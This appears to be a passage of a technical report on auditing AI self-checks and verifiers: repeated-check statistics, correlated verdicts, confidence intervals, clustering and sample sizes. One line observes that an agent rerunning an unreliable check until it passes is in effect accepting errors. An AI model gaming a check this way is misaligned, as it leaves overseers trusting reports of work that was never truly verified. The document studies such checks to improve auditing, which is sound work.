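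Jin and colleagues tried to get new evidence from the image. Their method has the model answer again, turns any disagreement between the two answers into a narrow question about the image, and puts that question to a fresh session that is given neither answer. The reply determines which answer is kept. Detection rose from 29% to about 60%, but the published figures imply that false alarms also doubled, from about 19% to 38%. Most of the change therefore came from rejecting more answers overall, with a modest gain in the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The method takes about nine requests to the model. A vote among nine ordinary checks accepted 76% of wrong answers, compared with 56% for this method, on the cases where both gave a verdict.

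In a smaller experiment, evidence helped only when it was relevant to the question. Five models judged statements about whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. Their verdicts were correct in 48% of attempts without help, 44% when they were given the region's true position along the irrelevant axis, and 57% when they were given it along the relevant axis. The models often failed to use the relevant position even though it fully determined the answer.

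An auditor can run the same comparison on errors that a self-check has missed. In the leave example, the auditor would run the check once as before and once with the added fact that leave includes both the first and last day. If the checker now rejects the function, it lacked information, and a clearer request or a reference document may be enough. If the checker still approves the function, the self-check needs a test it can run or a more capable checker. The auditor should also add the same fact when checking some correct functions, because a checker might treat any hint as a reason to object.

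## Asking for the same check several times

If a check catches an error on some runs and misses it on others, running it again may catch the error. Suppose a check misses 40% of errors, and the auditor runs it three times and rejects an output if any run flags an error. If every error has the same 40% chance of passing each run, all three runs miss only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of errors.

Now suppose the check always misses the same fifth of the errors, perhaps because the model has learned the wrong rule for counting leave, and misses each of the others a quarter of the time. One run still misses 20% + 80% × 25% = 40% of the errors. Three runs miss 20% + 80% × (25%)³ = 21.25%, and more runs can't bring the miss rate below 20%.

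In general, each error has its own acceptance probability, a, which is the chance that one run passes it. If the runs are independent for a given output, k runs all pass the error with probability aᵏ, so

false-acceptance rate after k runs = the mean of aᵏ over the agent's errors.

This is never smaller than the kth power of the mean of a, which the first calculation used. That calculation treats all errors as equally easy to catch, so it is optimistic whenever some errors are harder to catch than others.

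In the second example, the first run catches 60 of 100 errors, the second catches 15 of the remaining 40, and the third catches about 4 of the remaining 25. Later runs catch a smaller share because the easy errors are gone, not because the check has become worse. After three runs, about 21 errors are left, and the check can't catch 20 of them.

### Why reliability grows slowly

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (July 2026) works out the consequences for a cascade, a series of checks that an output must pass in full. It assumes that runs on the same output are independent and equally likely to accept it, but that this likelihood varies between errors. These assumptions suit repeated checks by one model in fresh sessions at a temperature above 0, but not a second review in the same session, because the model can see its first verdict.

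The paper describes the spread of acceptance probabilities with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The number of runs that pass an error then follows a beta-binomial distribution, and the chance that all k runs pass it is

α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (α + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1).

The correlation between two verdicts on the same error is ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). At ρ = 0, every error has the same acceptance probability. At ρ = 1, the check catches some errors every time and misses the rest every time, so repeating it catches no additional errors.

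The table compares three sets of errors for which one run misses 40%. In the last column, α is 2/3 and β is 1.

| Runs | Every error passes 40% of the time | A fifth always pass, the rest pass 25% of the time | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 21.3% | 18.2% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 20.1% | 11.8% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 20.0% | 6.3% |

In the first column, each extra run removes 60% of the remaining errors. With a beta distribution, the false-acceptance rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/k^β, so here doubling the number of runs only halves it. This is because most errors that survive k runs have an acceptance probability within about 1/k of 1, and doubling k halves the width of that range.

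In the paper's example, the agent is right half the time, one run misses 30% of errors, the correlation between runs (ρ) is 0.3, and there are no false alarms. Of the outputs that pass all ten runs, 1.8% are wrong. If the runs were independent, the figure would be 0.0006%, about 3,000 times lower.

Errors that the check never catches also put a ceiling on pass reliability. If they make up a share u of all errors and the agent is right with probability p, then

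highest possible pass reliability = p / [p + (1 − p)u].

For an agent that is right 30% of the time, with u = 20%, the ceiling is 68%.

### Estimating the ceiling from repeated verdicts

The average false-acceptance rate isn't enough to determine the largest share of errors that repeating a check can catch. If one run misses 40% of errors, the share that the check never catches, however many times it runs, could be anything from 0% to 40%.

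The auditor can run the check R times on each of the agent's own wrong outputs and count the passes, X. For each error and any k up to R, the auditor then calculates the share of all possible groups of k verdicts that contain only passes. If an error passes four runs out of five, six of the ten possible pairs contain only passes, so its share for k = 2 is 60%. The average share over all errors, written mₖ, estimates the false-acceptance rate after k runs.

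Two runs per error are enough to estimate the correlation:

ρ = (m₂ − m₁²) / [m₁(1 − m₁)]

With m₁ = 40% and m₂ = 25%, as in the last two columns of the table, this gives 0.09/0.24 = 0.375. The same two numbers also limit the share of errors that the check never catches, which can't exceed

(m₂ − m₁²) / (1 − 2m₁ + m₂).

Here the limit is 0.09/0.45 = 20%. The second column reaches this limit, while the third has no errors that always pass. With only two runs per error, an auditor can't distinguish between these two columns, however many errors they collect.

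More runs narrow the range but may not settle the question. The cascade paper simulates two sets of errors. In the first, a tenth of the errors always pass the check, and in the second, that same tenth pass 97% of the time. If the agent is right half the time, the ceiling is 91% in the first case and 100% in the second. Five runs per error give almost identical data for the two sets, because an error that passes 97% of the time still passes all five runs 86% of the time. Fifty runs per error separate them. For most audits the difference hardly matters, since few users will run a check often enough to catch an error that passes 97% of the time.

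All the paper's tests use simulated verdicts. With 4,000 errors and a true ρ of 0.30, two runs per error gave an estimate of 0.27, and three or more gave nearly exact estimates. Few auditors will have 4,000 labelled errors. The simulated errors also followed the paper's assumptions, so the tests don't show that real verdicts follow them.

### Three ways to combine the verdicts

Rejecting an output if any run flags it catches the most errors but also raises the most false alarms. An auditor who saves each run's verdict can compare this rule with two others on the same runs. The table shows the results for three runs of a check that misses 40% of errors and flags 10% of correct outputs.

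| Rule | Errors missed if all are equally hard to catch | Errors missed if a fifth always pass | False alarms if independent | False alarms if always on the same outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if any run objects | 6.4% | 21.3% | 27.1% | 10% |
| Follow the majority | 35.2% | 32.5% | 2.8% | 10% |
| Accept if any run passes | 78.4% | 66.3% | 0.1% | 10% |

An agent that reruns an unreliable check until it passes is following the last rule, perhaps without anyone having chosen it.

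A majority vote reinforces whichever verdict the check gives more often for a particular output. It helps with errors that a single run catches more than half the time but makes other errors even more likely to pass, so it is poorly suited to a lenient check. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier mistakes, reports that one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. It also reports that the outputs on which verifiers disagreed were mostly wrong. A split vote is therefore a reason to suspect the output, but the majority verdict alone doesn't show that the vote was split.

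Some checkers have the opposite fault and reject too many correct answers. The same review describes a model that accepted only 2.0% of artificially corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. If that model checked each answer several times and its false alarms were independent, rejecting every answer that drew an objection would discard most of the correct work.

In practice, false alarms are often not independent. In *VerifierBench*, most of them came from checking programs that rejected everything. One batch of 222 programs contained 68 to 75 of these, depending on the test condition. Running such a program again would produce the same rejection, so a majority vote among its runs would remove none of its false alarms. To remove them, the agent would have to write a new program.

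Too many runs can even lower pass reliability. In another calculated example from the cascade paper, the agent is right half the time, and one run passes 30% of wrong outputs and 67% of correct ones. Pass reliability rises from 69% with one run to 79% with five, then falls to 62% with twenty. If the runs were independent, it would be almost perfect after twenty. It falls because few correct outputs in this example are almost certain to pass, so repeated checks eventually remove correct outputs faster than the errors most likely to pass. After twenty runs, only about 1% of correct outputs would still pass.

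### Repeated checks of mathematical proofs

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested two of these rules with real models on 300 graded solutions to olympiad problems. One rule rejected a proof if any run objected, and the other took a majority vote. They scored each rule on its detection rate and the share of correct proofs it passed. Adding runs kept improving the score under the first rule but barely changed it under the majority vote. Their explanation is that any single run is unlikely to find a subtle flaw, so the runs that miss it outvote the one that finds it.

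Results improved when the checks covered the whole proof first, then each half and then each quarter, stopping at the first flaw. With up to seven checks by GPT-5-mini, detection rose from about 68% (calculated from the published scores) to 84%, and false alarms rose from 8% to 14%. Repetition alone doesn't explain the gain, because the later checks each cover only part of the proof.

Many of those false alarms may have been correct objections. The researchers examined 20 proofs that were labeled correct but that GPT-5 had rejected. Nine contained a critical error, nine had minor flaws, and GPT-5's objections to the other two were groundless. Of 20 objections from the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were groundless.

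Repeating a check stops helping much sooner for some errors than for others. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) pooled the objections from eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini. Together, the runs found about 90% of the wrong steps in a set of competition solutions. In 100 research papers with 109 errors that the authors had later corrected, they missed roughly 40% of the errors. Because the objections were pooled, each extra run could add false objections but could not remove any.

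A smaller test used 24 errors that expert referees had found in AI-written proofs of research problems. One run of GPT-5.5 found 54% of them, and further runs added almost nothing. The researchers then had the model rewrite each proof as self-contained blocks, each stating what it assumed and what it proved, and check every block separately. One run found 66% of the errors this way, and repeating the checks raised that to 71%, or about one more error. Repeating the ordinary check would add almost nothing if the model had a probability near 1 of accepting each error it missed, but 24 errors are too few to rule out a slow improvement.

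### Two studies of correlated verdicts

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, September 2026) measures a related kind of correlation. Some training methods have a model answer the same question several times and reward the answers that a grading program accepts. Xin studied 24,998 questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B had answered eight times each, and reports an intraclass correlation of 0.530 (95% interval 0.500 to 0.560) between grading errors on the same question. By this estimate, eight answers carry about as much information about grading errors as 1.7 independent ones.

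The correlation was close to zero for answers with units, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. This may be because a program that can't interpret a notation will misjudge every answer written in it.

Xin calculated the 0.530 from grading programs' verdicts on eight separate outputs, so it does not estimate ρ for a self-check repeated on the same answer. A rule-based grading program gives the same verdict whenever it sees the same answer, so rerunning it would add no information. Xin also cautions that the correlation may partly reflect some questions being harder than others. Because the calculation did not use the study's human labels, the correlation may also partly measure how often the answers were wrong together.

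*VStress* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of shared mistakes by simulating 512 items with known labels and five verdicts on each item. Each verdict had a 35% chance of being wrong. When the mistakes were independent, a majority vote raised balanced accuracy from 65.8% to 77.4%. When the chance of a wrong verdict was 65% instead, the vote lowered balanced accuracy from 35.9% to 23.6%.

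They then made the other four verdicts copy the first on a growing share of the items. In this simulation, the gain from voting fell from 11.0 percentage points with no copying to 6.0 when about half the items had copied verdicts, and to zero when all of them did.

The paper also reports results for real checkers. Five calls to checkers that made different mistakes reached a balanced accuracy of 80.2%, compared with 72.2% for five calls that shared a cause of error and 71.9% for a single call. These results deserve little weight because the paper doesn't name the models and some of its figures contradict one another. For example, it reports that checkers from different model families disagreed on 43% of verdicts and had a correlation of 0.69, which can't both be true.

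### Checking again after each repair

Agents often change their work between checks, so a later round may not examine the same output. Samanta and colleagues studied this using eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and questions about mathematics, science and everyday knowledge. Each model wrote its reasoning one step at a time and then judged its answer. If it rejected the answer, it went back to the first step it judged faulty and continued from there. The loop ended when the model approved an answer, could find no faulty step, or had completed ten rounds.

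Models located errors more easily when the reasoning was written in separate steps. Depending on the model, 36% to 90% of attempts to find the faulty step left only sound reasoning in place, compared with 17% to 67% when the model had to quote the error from continuous text.

On the first check, the models detected 55% of wrong answers and passed 89% of correct ones. Over all rounds, they detected 75.7% of wrong answers but passed only 74.9% of correct ones. In later rounds, they increasingly failed to recognise correct answers.

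Part of this change could come from selection, because only answers that the model has rejected stay in the loop. In the example where a fifth of errors always pass, the first run flags 60 of 100 errors, all from the 80 that it catches three quarters of the time. If the second run examined only those 60 outputs, unchanged, its detection rate would be 75% instead of 60%, although the check was the same. Correct answers that the model tends to misjudge would accumulate in the loop in the same way.

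Overall, the loop corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong. If these rates applied to every agent, the loop would raise accuracy only for agents that were right less than about 73% of the time without it.

The benefit varied greatly with the quality of the check. Qwen2.5-7B detected 15% of its wrong answers on the first check and gained 0.6 percentage points in accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B detected 88% and gained 11 points, or 22 when it could use its explanation of the error while rewriting the answer. Even the weaker models gained substantially with an outside grader, so their own checks were limiting them more than their ability to fix wrong answers.

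Samanta and colleagues also tried a different check. The model answered questions about individual facts and calculations without seeing its solution, then compared the results with the solution. Qwen2.5-14B's first-round detection rate rose from 21% to 52%, but the share of correct answers it passed fell from 97% to 90%. Averaged over all eight models, detection rose only from 55% to 59%, and the share of correct answers passed did not change.

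## How many cases an audit needs

A check that detects 60% of an agent's errors in the long run will flag 12 out of 20 wrong outputs on average, but it could easily flag 9 or 15. An auditor with 20 cases might therefore report a detection rate of 45% or 75% even if the labels, the prompt and the choice of errors are all sound.

### Precision depends on the number of wrong outputs

If an auditor draws n wrong outputs independently and the true detection rate is p, the observed rate varies from audit to audit with a standard deviation of √[p(1 − p)/n]. This is the standard error. In large samples, about 95% of audits land within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the usual 95% confidence interval is the observed rate plus or minus

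h = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n].

Solving for n gives the number of wrong outputs needed for an interval with half-width h:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/h².

For a detection rate near 60%, a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.24/0.0025, or about 369 wrong outputs. An interval of plus or minus 10 points requires 93. An auditor who can't predict the rate can assume the worst case, a rate of 50%, which requires 385 wrong outputs for plus or minus 5 points and 97 for plus or minus 10.

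Only wrong outputs count toward a detection rate. If the agent errs on 10% of tasks, the auditor has to run and label about 3,690 tasks to find 369 natural errors. With only 200 tasks, the auditor will find about 20 errors and know the detection rate to within about 21 percentage points.

The strong agent from the scoring example, with 900 correct outputs and 100 wrong ones, shows how unevenly one audit can measure different things.

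| Measure | Cases it rests on | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 100 wrong outputs | 60% ± 9.6 points |
| False-alarm rate | 900 correct outputs | 10% ± 2.0 points |
| Pass reliability | 850 passed outputs | 95% ± 1.4 points |

Medical researchers plan studies of diagnostic tests in the same way. In *What is the significance of a new breast mass*, the assessment was expected to detect 95% of cancers. Measuring that rate to within 5 points, the study's target, takes 73 women with cancer. About 20% of the women referred to the clinic have cancer, so the study needed 73/0.20 = 365 women. *Training of Field-Workers for Rapid Assessment of Scabies Prevalence* describes Buderer's method, which adds a second calculation for people without the disease and uses the larger total. In an audit, the larger total usually comes from the calculation for the detection rate, unless the agent is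 wrong more often than it is right.

The number of errors in a fixed batch of tasks is uncertain, so the auditor can keep adding tasks until there are 369 errors. This doesn't bias the detection rate as long as the decision to stop doesn't depend on the check's verdicts, as it would if the auditor stopped when the rate looked good.

### When the usual interval fails

The formula above relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested this approximation on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions each. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results thousands of times, also fell short of 95%.

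Near 0% and 100% the failure is obvious. The table compares four 95% intervals for a check tested on 20 wrong outputs.

| Method | 19 of 20 detected | 20 of 20 detected |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 85% to 105% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 76% to 99% | 84% to 100% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 75% to 99.9% | 83% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 76% to 99% | 84% to 99.9% |

The Wilson interval for x detections among n wrong outputs is

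[x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)] / (n + 3.84).

The Wilson interval is similar to adding about two detections and two misses to the data, which keeps it between 0% and 100%. The exact interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. The Bayesian interval treats every detection rate as equally likely at first, then updates on the results. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval, each of which takes one line of code. For 60 detections in 100 cases, all four methods agree to within about one percentage point.

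Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the normal approximation for evaluations with a large number of questions. Audits rarely have that many wrong outputs, so the advice of Bowyer and colleagues fits them better. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals below 100 cases, based on separate simulations. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 cases or 15 human labels. That cutoff is partly a judgement call, but a user can learn very little from a detection rate based on 12 errors.

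The Bayesian method also handles measures that aren't simple proportions. The auditor draws a few thousand plausible pairs of detection and false-alarm rates, calculates d′ or Youden's J from each pair, and reports the range that contains the middle 95%. For the strong agent's check, d′ is about 1.5, give or take 0.3, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 wrong outputs. The auditor can also use the draws to estimate the probability that the true detection rate is above 50%, which is about 98% with 60 detections in 100.

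### Claims of near-perfect checking

Suppose a check detects every error in the test set. If its true miss rate were q, the chance of no misses in n independent wrong outputs would be (1 − q)ⁿ. The auditor can rule out any q that makes this chance less than 5%, so supporting a miss rate below q takes

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q).

For q = 1% this gives 299. Zero misses in 299 wrong outputs therefore supports a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence. A quick approximation, the rule of three, puts the upper limit at 3/n. (This is a one-sided limit, so it is slightly tighter than the two-sided intervals above.)

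A check can miss an error and still pass the audit if the plan allowed for it. The same claim then needs 473 wrong outputs with at most one miss, or 628 with at most two. A larger test that tolerates a few misses is fairer to a good check, which can easily fail a zero-miss test. A check that misses 0.5% of errors, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 wrong outputs in the zero-miss test. A check that misses 0.1% has a 74% chance.

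If the agent errs on 10% of tasks, finding 299 errors takes about 2,990 tasks. Claims about pass reliability require far fewer tasks, because finding no errors in 299 passed outputs supports a pass reliability above 99%. But an agent that is nearly always right could meet that standard with a check that passes everything.

A count of zero errors can easily look like stronger evidence than it is, as Kwon (2026) shows in *We Fixed the Scorer First*. One arrangement of AI code reviewers made 178 claims about code, and a scoring model judged none of them wrong. Kwon calculates a two-sided upper limit of about 2.1% on the error rate but does not rely on it, partly because the claims came from repeated reviews of only eight files and so were not independent. If the scorer's verdicts within each file were bound to agree, the evidence would amount to eight successes in eight trials, and the formula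 above would give an upper limit of 31%. Without any failures, we can't see whether failures cluster, so we can't tell which limit is closer to the truth.

### Clusters and effective sample size

Eight checks of the same output give eight verdicts but much less than eight verdicts' worth of information. If there are m observations per cluster, with an intraclass correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is larger than it would be for independent observations by a factor called the design effect:

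design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect. Xin's figure of 1.7 for eight answers comes from this calculation. With a correlation ρ of 0.53, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.71, and 8/4.71 = 1.7. Eight self-checks with the same correlation would also be equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. Adding more such checks can't raise the effective sample size above 1/ρ, which is 1.9 here.

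An auditor who checked 47 wrong outputs eight times each would have 376 verdicts, but these would carry only about as much information as 80 independent verdicts. The margin of error would therefore be about plus or minus 11 points, rather than the 5 points expected from 376 independent verdicts.

Besides repeated checks, clusters may come from several attempts at one task that share a misunderstanding, or from functions in one project that share a faulty library. The 150 planted errors in *Cross-Context Review* came in groups of five, and even a modest correlation of 0.2 within each group would reduce the effective sample size to about 83.

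In Kwon's experiment, each of the eight files had a planted defect, and each arrangement of reviewers went over every file three times. One arrangement found the defect 0, 3, 3, 3, 0, 2, 2 and 1 times, or 14 times in 24 reviews. Treating the reviews as independent gives a detection rate of 58%, plus or minus 20 points. The simplest correction is to calculate one rate per file and treat the eight rates as the data. The standard error of their mean is 15 points, and with so few clusters the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.36, so the interval becomes plus or minus 36 points. When Kwon treated the file as the unit, the p-values for two comparisons between arrangements rose from 0.017 and 0.019 to 0.0625 and 0.109, so neither was still significant.

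When clusters differ in size, Miller recommends clustered standard errors. The calculation starts from the ordinary standard error and adds a term for every pair of results in the same cluster:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all such pairs.

Here s is 1 for a detected error and 0 for a missed one, s̄ is the average, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If results in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller applied this to Anthropic models on three question sets.

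| Question set | What forms a cluster | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One question in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The design effect is the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the unclustered one, so the 9,622 questions in DROP gave about as much information as 1,030 independent questions. The correction is negligible for RACE-H, although it also asks about passages of text, so an auditor can't tell from the layout of the data how large the correction will be.

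The choice of cluster also affects how strong a result appears. In the pilot data for *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), three models reviewed the same code changes. When Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues treated every review as independent, they found an apparently significant link between code quality and the number of tokens a review used (p = 0.044). Allowing for similarity between reviews of the same change raised the p-value to 0.19, and allowing for similarity between changes from the same project raised it to 0.25. The pilot measured token use instead of detection, but clustering affects both in the same way. Clustering at the highest level at which cases plausibly resemble one another is safest, provided enough clusters remain.

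Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that even the corrected intervals are too narrow when there are few clusters. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate reached the intended coverage at every sample size. The model describes the spread of those rates with a beta distribution, like the one for repeated checks in the previous section.

### New cases or repeated checks

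With K checks on each of n wrong outputs, the variance of the estimated detection rate is

p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]/n.

More checks per output shrink only the second term in the brackets, while more outputs shrink the whole expression. Miller gives an example where difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so ρ is 1/3. Going from one run per question to two lowers the variance by a third, four runs lower it by half, and no number of runs can lower it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions and running each once takes the same total number of runs as running the original questions twice, but lowers the variance by half.

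So a new wrong output is always worth more than another check of an old one, but it also costs more. If C is the cost of obtaining and labelling one wrong output and c the cost of one check, the best number of checks per output is

K = √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

Suppose running and labelling a task costs $2 and one task in ten goes wrong, so finding each wrong output costs $20. Each check costs $0.50. With ρ = 0.53, the formula gives six checks per output. The auditor would then need 225 wrong outputs for a margin of plus or minus 5 points, instead of 369 with one check each, and the cost would fall from about $7,600 to $5,200. With ρ = 0.9, the formula gives two checks per output. Repeating checks is therefore a reasonable way to save money when errors are rare and expensive to label, as long as the analysis doesn't count the repeats as new cases.

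The auditor needs a pilot to estimate ρ. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) ran most of its agents 64 times on each question, and Xin reports that its estimates of the correlation settled after 8 to 16 runs. An auditor with many outputs can use fewer runs on each. The estimate should come from the checker under audit, because consistency between runs varies by model. When Gullstrand Heander and colleagues repeated 27 reviews three times, the correlation between token costs was about 0.95 for two of the models and 0.70 for the third.

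Repeats add nothing if the check always gives the same verdict on the same output, but the auditor can't know this without repeating some cases. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs would agree on every task, one run per task gives the exact score, but a single run can't show that the others would agree. The paper therefore uses some of its runs as repeats and sets the width of the interval from them.

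*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) runs a small pilot on every task and then adds runs where the outcomes varied most. Ideally, the number of runs is proportional to the standard deviation of the outcome, so an output that passes half the time gets five times as many checks as one that passes 99% of the time. However, a small pilot can miss variation. An output that passes 90% of the time will pass both of two pilot checks 81% of the time, and will then appear not to vary.

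Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 instead of repeating runs. In the evenly spread example, the model would always get a question right if it previously did so 60% of the time, and always get it wrong if the rate was 40%. This triples the variation between questions, and repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it. The average may also shift, so the auditor would be measuring a different check from the one people use.

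### A fixed test set or the wider set of tasks

How useful repeats are also depends on what the detection rate is meant to describe. A report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions of that kind that the test could have contained.

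The same distinction applies to a detection rate. Suppose the auditor has 100 wrong outputs, the check detects 60% of them on average, and ρ is 0.53.

| | One check per output | Eight checks per output |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate on these 100 outputs | ± 6.6 points | ± 2.3 points |
| Detection rate on all such outputs | ± 9.6 points | ± 7.4 points |

The first row excludes the uncertainty that comes from which errors the auditor happened to collect. It suits a developer who reruns the same 100 cases after every prompt change. A user who will give the agent new tasks needs the second row, and an unexplained "60% ± 2.3" in a report will probably mislead that user. According to NIST's overview *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

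Even the wider interval applies to real use only if the test cases are like a random sample of that use. If the auditor planted the errors, the interval describes the rate for errors planted in the same way.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models for estimating the wider rate. In an audit, such a model would predict the log-odds of detection from an overall level plus a random effect for each output, much as Jin and colleagues did for acceptance of wrong answers. In tests on 22 language models and three benchmarks, the mixed models gave estimates similar to plain averages, with narrower intervals. Mixed models also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged roughly 83% on two groups of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. Results on the table problems were more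 consistent for each question but varied more between questions than results on the fallacy problems. A check that behaved like the table problems would call for more cases, while one that behaved like the fallacy problems would benefit more from repeated runs of each case.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, and mixed models are hard to fit to small samples. Arawjo notes that Keller and colleagues analysed only right-or-wrong results and that they acknowledge very small benchmarks limit any method of this type. An auditor with 30 wrong outputs will do better with a Wilson interval, or with a Bayesian model if the outputs are clustered.

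### Detection rates for small groups

An audit with 200 wrong outputs may include only four of a particular type, such as performance bugs. If the check missed all four, its raw detection rate for that type is 0%, which is a poor prediction of its rate on the next forty. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute for hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate all the groups, such as types of error, together. Through partial pooling, each group's estimate moves towards the overall average, and it moves further when the group is small. The paper recommends this particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

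A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose detection rates for different types of error average 60%, and the spread between types makes that average worth four extra cases in each group. The estimate for a type is then

(4 × 60% + number detected)/(4 + number tested).

The estimate is 2.4/8 = 30% when a group has 4 cases and none are detected. It falls to 2.4/44, or about 5%, when none of 40 are detected, because the group's own results then far outweigh the average.

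In a full analysis, the model uses the data to determine how much to pool, and it pools less when detection rates differ greatly between error types. With only a few types, it can't estimate well how much the rates vary, so its starting assumptions matter more. Partial pooling can also hide a type of error that the check never detects, which is what an auditor is looking for. The auditor should therefore publish the raw counts next to the pooled estimates, and collect or plant more errors of any type whose raw detection rate is alarmingly low.

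### Planning by purpose

Using a fixed share of an existing test set is a poor substitute for these calculations. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) examined how much of a benchmark is needed to reach the same decisions about agents as the full benchmark. It took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld and 90% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Lite, even 95% of the tasks left 27% of comparisons undecided.

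The numbers in the table are for one check per output, independent cases and correct labels. If the cases are clustered, the auditor should multiply the numbers by the design effect. More cases won't remove errors in the labels. Comparing two checks on the same outputs needs a different calculation. The last column is for an agent that errs on 10% of tasks and a check that passes 85% of the agent's outputs, as with the strong agent above.

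| Purpose | Cases needed | Tasks to run and label |
|---|---|---|
| Rough detection rate (60% ± 10 points) | 93 wrong outputs | 930 |
| Precise detection rate (60% ± 5 points) | 369 wrong outputs | 3,690 |
| Separate detection rates for four types of error (± 10 points each) | 97 wrong outputs of each type | 3,880, if the types are equally common |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 wrong outputs, no misses | 590 |
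| Miss rate below 1% | 299 wrong outputs, no misses | 2,990 |
| False-alarm rate (10% ± 3 points) | 385 correct outputs | 428 |
| Pass reliability (95% ± 2 points) | 457 passed outputs | 538 |
| Pass reliability above 99% | 299 passed outputs, none wrong | 352 |

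## Comparing two ways of checking

Suppose an auditor has saved 100 wrong outputs and checked each one in the original session and again in a fresh one. The fresh check detects 60 errors and the same-session check detects 50. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor has to compare the two verdicts on each output and count how often they disagree.

| | Same-session check detects the error | Same-session check misses it | Total |
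|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh check detects the error | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Fresh check misses it | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

McNemar's test uses only the 30 outputs on which the checks disagree, because the 70 on which they agree give no evidence about which check is better. If the checks were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 10, in either direction, would then occur 9.9% of the time, so this result isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

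When there are many disagreements, a quick approximation is enough. With b disagreements favouring one check and c favouring the other, the result is significant at the 5% level if (b − c)²/(b + c) is above 3.84. Here it is 10²/30 = 3.33, so the difference is not significant. The *evalci* software (Chandrahas, 2026) uses exact coin-toss probabilities below 25 disagreements and an approximation above that.

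The exact test can't give a significant result at the 5% level with fewer than six disagreements. Six in the same direction give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 3.1%, but five give 6.3%. A small audit can therefore be unable to produce a significant result, whatever it finds. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) reports an experiment on correcting answers in which the model had got only four of 60 problems wrong, so even a method that fixed all four could not have produced a significant result. Similarly, if a same-session check detects 15 of 20 errors, a fresh check that detects all 20 is ahead on only five, which is too few.

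### How many wrong outputs to collect

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. If d is the share of wrong outputs on which the checks disagree and g is the gain in detection rate, a McNemar test at the 5% level has 80% power with

n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²)]² / g².

If the fresh check alone catches 20% of errors and the same-session check alone catches 10%, d is 0.30 and g is 0.10:

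n = [1.96 × 0.548 + 0.84 × 0.539]² / 0.01 = 1.527² / 0.01 = 233.1, or 234 wrong outputs.

A slightly simpler formula from *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives 228. In the paper's simulations, the exact test had about three percentage points less power than the approximate one, so an auditor who plans to use the exact test should collect about 20 more outputs.

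If each check had its own set of outputs, the auditor would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² = 385 per check.

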